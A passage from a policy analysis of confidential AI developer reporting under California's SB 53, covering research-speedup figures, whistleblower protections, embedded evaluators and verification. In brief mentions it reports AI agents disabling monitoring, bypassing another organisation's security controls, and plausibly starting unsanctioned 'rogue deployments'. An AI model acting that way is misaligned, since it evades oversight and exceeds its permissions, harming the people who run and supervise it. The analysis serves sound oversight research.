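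In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls. Engadget describes this as a reversal because OpenAI had opposed a California safety bill in 2024, although that bill was SB 1047, not SB 53.

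OpenAI asked for a stricter law, which a developer that simply feared regulators would not do. But the request was less of a sacrifice than it might seem, because OpenAI was already promising better monitoring after the attack, and a law would impose the same expense on its competitors. Some tightening of the rules was also likely by then, and a company that makes proposals early can influence the new rules. OpenAI hinted that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard.

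The proposal also mostly addresses what developers do, and affects what they report only indirectly. Monitoring would produce more evidence of incidents, and developers would have to report any that were serious enough. The measures Engadget describes would not make the internal-use summaries more detailed or add research speedup to them.

A month later, at the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A company could consistently hold both positions, for example if it wants one national rule and accepts state rules until there is one. It could also be telling each government what that government wants to hear. Each government can learn from the news what the company told the other, but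 neither has a strong reason to hold the company to it.

Companies were less willing to answer questions in public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent senior staff to testify under oath at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said all of them except Meta agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not appear even after the city subpoenaed SpaceX. Menin complained that none of the four companies present could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic.

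Fear for their reputations seems a likelier reason for the companies' reluctance to testify than fear of informing rivals, since questioners at a public hearing were unlikely to ask for a breakdown of research workflows. Sworn answers can also become evidence in a later lawsuit. And the companies may not know how large the risk is, in which case a private hearing would have produced no better answer.

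### Which fear fits best

The table sets the evidence against each explanation.

| Main fear | Conduct that fits | Conduct that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Publishing percentages without methods or computing budgets; xAI's lawsuit over training data | Announcing how fast AI is taking over research; allegedly giving the attorney general little beyond public material |
| Regulators | The alleged response to the subpoenas; the trade groups' objection to confidential summaries | Anthropic publishing a high figure while California was preparing tougher rules; OpenAI's call for a stricter SB 53 |
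| Reputation | Agreeing to testify in New York only under threat of a subpoena | OpenAI reporting that its own agents had disabled monitoring |

None of these explanations fits every case, probably because developers have different fears about different information. Fear of rivals best explains what the published claims about research leave out, but it doesn't explain well how OpenAI handled incidents, for which legal liability is a more natural explanation. Reputation seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026, when both were publishing alarming findings about their own models. But both companies also had reasons to appear frank then, because public alarm was growing and new rules looked likely.

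A private channel should help most with the details behind a speedup figure, such as the computing budget and the breakdown of tasks. Companies leave these out in public, plausibly to keep them from rivals. A private channel should help much less with incidents, because companies also fear the officials who receive the report.

This inference from public behaviour could be wrong. Outsiders can't see the private reports, so they can't compare how candid developers were before they had a private channel with how candid they are now. Even Cal OES has nothing from before 2026 to compare its summaries with, but it could compare each summary with what the same company was publishing at the time. If Anthropic's third-quarter summary contained less about automated research than its September index, the channel added nothing on that subject.

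The proposed duty to disclose how much computing developers devote to automated research could soon provide better evidence about their motives. California legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and CalMatters does not specify whether companies would report the figure to the public or only to the state. If legislators drafted both versions, a developer that feared rivals would oppose the public one and accept the confidential one, while a developer that feared a cap on automated research would oppose both, because a state would look at that figure first when considering a cap.

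## Who can check a private report, and what do outsiders lose?

Anyone can look for mistakes in a claim that a developer publishes about its research, but if the developer sends the claim only to Cal OES, a few officials have to find any mistakes themselves.

Outside readers do find weaknesses in developers' risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report with a section on automated AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims, reviewed the section and judged that its conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey was little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could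 speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw more than the public did: a version of the report with five passages that the public version lacked, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An official given a one-page summary of the same assessment would have seen the conclusion, but perhaps not that it depended on a survey.

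Suppose the developer in the running example surveys its staff and tells Cal OES that its research speedup is 1.5, when a careful study would have found 3.6. If it had published the figure, researchers could have criticised the survey, and employees could have objected that the number didn't match their own work. Investors might have asked why the company was telling them something more impressive. Other governments lose too, because a British official who can't see the summary can't compare it with AISI's test results.

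Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. ARI expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. These checks are even weaker for the internal-use summaries, because journalists can't read them and the attorney general has no express right to read them. ARI also pointed out that SB 53 doesn't require a company that finds a catastrophic risk to reduce it. A confidential summary creates no public pressure, which might otherwise make the company act.

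The main defence of confidentiality is that it gets regulators more detail. Charnock and colleagues would keep public reports at a high level and have developers give regulators or trusted third parties the specifics, such as which training pipelines use AI and how much autonomy the AI has. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws more generally, arguing that requiring openness is a sensible first step because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. That argument applies better to the frameworks developers publish than to summaries that only Cal OES reads.

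### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53's ban on materially false statements might not catch the developer that reported 1.5, because a company that trusted its own survey could claim it had acted reasonably and in good faith. That defence would be much weaker if the company's finance team had already done the careful study and found 3.6, but the state would first have to learn that the study existed.

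An employee could reveal it. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe, and reports, that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In court, the employee must show that reporting probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

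However, the term "covered employee" includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would probably qualify, but the analyst in finance who measured the speedup probably wouldn't. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

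The analyst could still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force for other employees. That section protects reports of suspected violations of law. Leaving a speedup out of a summary probably isn't a violation, so the analyst would need to know that the company had told Cal OES something false. The analyst can't know that without seeing the summary, and the official who has read it doesn't know about the study.

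SB 53's own protection also covers employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or covered colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to Cal OES, although that agency holds the summaries, or to private evaluators such as METR.

A dispute at OpenAI suggests why the last omission matters. In October 2026 the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but an employee who reads about the case could reasonably decide that talking to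 an evaluator is risky.

### Auditors and the state's own staff

Cal OES could look for errors itself if it had staff who understood AI research. SB 53 included no appropriation, so the agency would need another source of money to pay them. It would also need a developer's cooperation to see anything beyond the summary.

Illinois's frontier AI law will instead require independent audits from 2028. California legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53. An auditor with access to a company's records could ask how the company arrived at a speedup of 1.5 and whether anyone had measured the speedup another way.

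California has since passed two laws that could produce such auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. In September 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on both. Developers still have no general duty to use these auditors, which is why his November recommendations propose one.

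### METR's assessment of four companies

The best evidence that confidentiality leads developers to disclose more detail comes from an assessment by METR, not from a government channel. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine the risks of the AI agents they used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working on a task. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and about trends in the pace of progress.

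A regulator interested in research speedup would want much of the same information. SB 53 doesn't require developers to give Cal OES any of it, though they can choose to include some in a summary.

METR first wrote a private report for each of four companies. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR published one report on all four. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to stop. Outsiders therefore learned something alarming about internal use that they could not have learned from any public record of the Cal OES summaries.

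The companies had no right to approve the published report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments. But they kept other kinds of control:

- Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Any company could remove or anonymise non-public facts about itself.
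- METR would mention a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR says companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with them.

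Companies' right to withdraw without public notice makes the report a weaker guide to the industry. In the unravelling example, the regulator could treat silence as an admission because it knew which developers were silent. If a fifth company had started METR's assessment and left after seeing its private report, readers would not have known. A government that requires reports can at least tell which developers have sent one.

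METR is reluctant to compare companies, so regulators also lose the information they would find most useful. To tell whether one developer's research is speeding up much more than the others', an official needs figures for each company. METR might give these to a government in private, but only if the companies agreed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei made the pledge on 12 September, and Altman matched it with a promise of employee-level access. Later that month, executives of six companies signed the White House accord and pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

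The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not ask to approve the full text.

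Another person told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. For example, the breakdown of tasks behind a speedup figure would help a rival copy the workflow, but an evaluator needs it to tell whether people still control the important steps.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives evaluators more access than any other announced so far. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same access as staff who assess risks from its models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing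 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these agreements. The blogger thezvi reviews the terms of all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares three of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert alignment or control | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
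| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged messages or, usually, model architecture | Selected models and data; approved staff | Selected models, tests and documents; approved staff |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact narrow categories agreed in advance, but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models used only internally |

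METR can publicly object if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, without revealing the redacted text. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These rights let outsiders learn about problems with the redactions, whereas under SB 53 even Cal OES has no way of knowing what a developer left out of a summary.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but makes it harder to publish informal knowledge that would contradict an official figure. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved can approach the evaluators, but Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*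 (2026). No evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The three researchers OpenAI fired also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They seem right about access, though the evaluators will still see things that no outsider could have seen a year earlier.

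Whether evaluators can check a developer's reports to governments depends more on what they assess than on how many of them there are. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI looks at whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could finish its work without learning whether OpenAI's summaries to Cal OES were accurate. METR is better placed at Anthropic because it can publish analyses of the company's practices.

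Evaluators can also have financial ties to the developers they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

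Secrets can also leak through evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, although the key was for public models. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The companies have discussed precautions such as having staff observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

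METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels and the use of animal codenames for unreleased models. Staff must also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could then work out which ones it has.

METR's rules also forbid staff to comment on companies on the basis of non-public information. If a developer publicly claimed a speedup of 1.5, a METR researcher who had seen a figure of 3.6 couldn't contradict it outside official publications. Evaluators probably need such rules to get access at all, but the rules mean that legislators shouldn't take an evaluator's silence as agreement.

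### Publishing part of a report

Governments could reduce what outsiders lose to secrecy by requiring the split between public and confidential reports that Charnock and colleagues propose. A guide by Delaney and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out a common format for reports to California, New York and the EU. They would mainly reserve for regulators the risk indicators about insiders who might misuse a model, and let the other indicators inform a public summary.

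Under such a rule, the developer in the running example might publish that AI does most of its research work and that its speedup is between 3 and 5. The confidential annex would contain the exact figure, the method and the breakdown of tasks. Researchers and employees could challenge the public range, and Cal OES could check it against the annex. The developer could not then tell investors that it was fast and officials that it was slow. The split would be safer still if the developer had to list publicly the kinds of information it had moved to the annex, as SB 53 already requires for redactions in published documents.

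Delayed publication would let outsiders see more, but later. If Cal OES published each summary after a year, much of what a rival could use would be out of date, though a description of the workflow might still be valuable. The prospect of publication could also lead developers to report more honestly in the first place. For example, the developer that fears a cap gains 1 by understating a large speedup in private. If it stood to lose 4 from exposure a year later, it would have a reason to be honest once it thought the chance of exposure was above one in four. But a year is a long time in AI, and the state might already have made its decision based on the false figure.

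### What an average reveals

A government could also publish industry-wide figures and keep each company's figure private. But with so few companies, as in the earlier example of New York's average, rivals can subtract the figures they know. If *n* developers report and their average is *A*, a developer that knows only its own figure, *x*, can calculate the others' total as *nA* − *x*. If only two developers report, that total is the other developer's exact figure.

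Suppose the developer in the running example reports 3.6 and two rivals report 2.0 and 1.6. The published average is 2.4, so the total is 7.2. The developer at 2.0 can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that the other two add up to 5.2. If neither can be below 1, the faster one must be between 2.6 and 4.2.

A developer's figure is easier to work out when it has just started reporting. Suppose a fourth developer starts reporting the next quarter, the other three figures stay the same, and the average rises from 2.4 to 2.5. The newcomer's figure is (4 × 2.5) − (3 × 2.4) = 2.8. Anyone who assumes that the other figures stayed about the same can calculate this, even without a figure of their own to subtract.

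The government could publish something other than an exact average. The table shows what three choices would reveal in the first quarter.

| Published figure | What the developer at 2.0 can work out | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Average: 2.4 | The faster of the other two is between 2.6 and 4.2 | The typical speedup, but not whether one company is far ahead |
| Highest: 3.6 | One of the other two is at exactly 3.6 | How fast the leading company's research has become |
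| Number above 3: one | One of the other two is above 3 | That one company has passed the threshold |

The count seems best for a legislature considering a limit on automated research. It shows that at least one company has passed a level that might justify action, but gives a rival only a rough idea of which company and by how much. The average is worse in both respects, because it gives the rival a narrower range and hides the company that matters most.

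These figures are no more reliable than the reports behind them. If the developer at 3.6 had reported 1.5, the average would have been 1.7, the count would have been zero, and nobody outside the company could have noticed.

### Checks that leave the data where it is

A regulator could verify some figures without keeping the records, for example by inspecting them in a secure room. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that auditors who need a model's weights examine them in facilities like those intelligence agencies use, where visitors hand over their phones and inspectors search for hidden devices. An official could assess a developer's breakdown of tasks in the same way and leave without a copy, but could still remember what it said.

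Secure computing could limit even what the official sees. A trusted virtual machine is a sealed environment on a computer that protects the data inside it and can produce evidence of which program it ran. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) presents research on this technology as a way to protect users' data. A regulator could adapt it to reporting in four steps:

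1. The regulator writes a program that calculates the share of computing that goes to internal models.
2. The developer reads the program to make sure it extracts nothing else.
3. The developer loads its computing logs into the sealed environment, which runs the program.
4. The regulator receives the percentage and evidence that the agreed program produced it.

The regulator would then have something close to a certifiable statement, which in Koessler's analysis can make a private channel work where unproven claims would fail. But the evidence covers only the calculation, and a developer could load incomplete logs. Someone would still have to compare the logs with other records, such as the company's electricity and rented computing bills. The method also works only for quantities that a company logs, so it can't be used for the research speedup itself.

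Even full access has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the test setting. Mother Jones reports that investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material to review in six days on site that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was sometimes wrong. A state auditor of automated research could face a similar volume of records.

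### California's plan for verification

The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026 would replace much of this voluntary checking with a legal duty. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Verification during development would cover the period when a developer uses a model only internally. Companies would also need verified protocols for shutting down their models.

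A verifier could ask the developer in the running example to show the study behind a speedup of 1.5. Legislators would still have to decide who reads the verifier's findings. If only Cal OES received the findings, outsiders would at least know that someone independent had examined the figures, but they couldn't judge how well.

The proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement makes verification more important, because it gives developers a stronger reason to understate how much of their research is done by AI. California would do better to have verifiers in place before it imposes a cap. If the cap came first, developers could become less honest in the summaries they already send the state, just as it started to depend on them.

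A cap on models that design their successors without human input would also need to define human input carefully. Suppose AI does 95 percent of a company's research work ten times faster than people did, and people do the rest at the old speed. The company's research would go about 6.9 times faster, or 1 / (0.05 + 0.095), yet it could truthfully claim that its models never work without human input. A verifier would need the breakdown of tasks to decide whether the remaining 5 percent amounted to real control.
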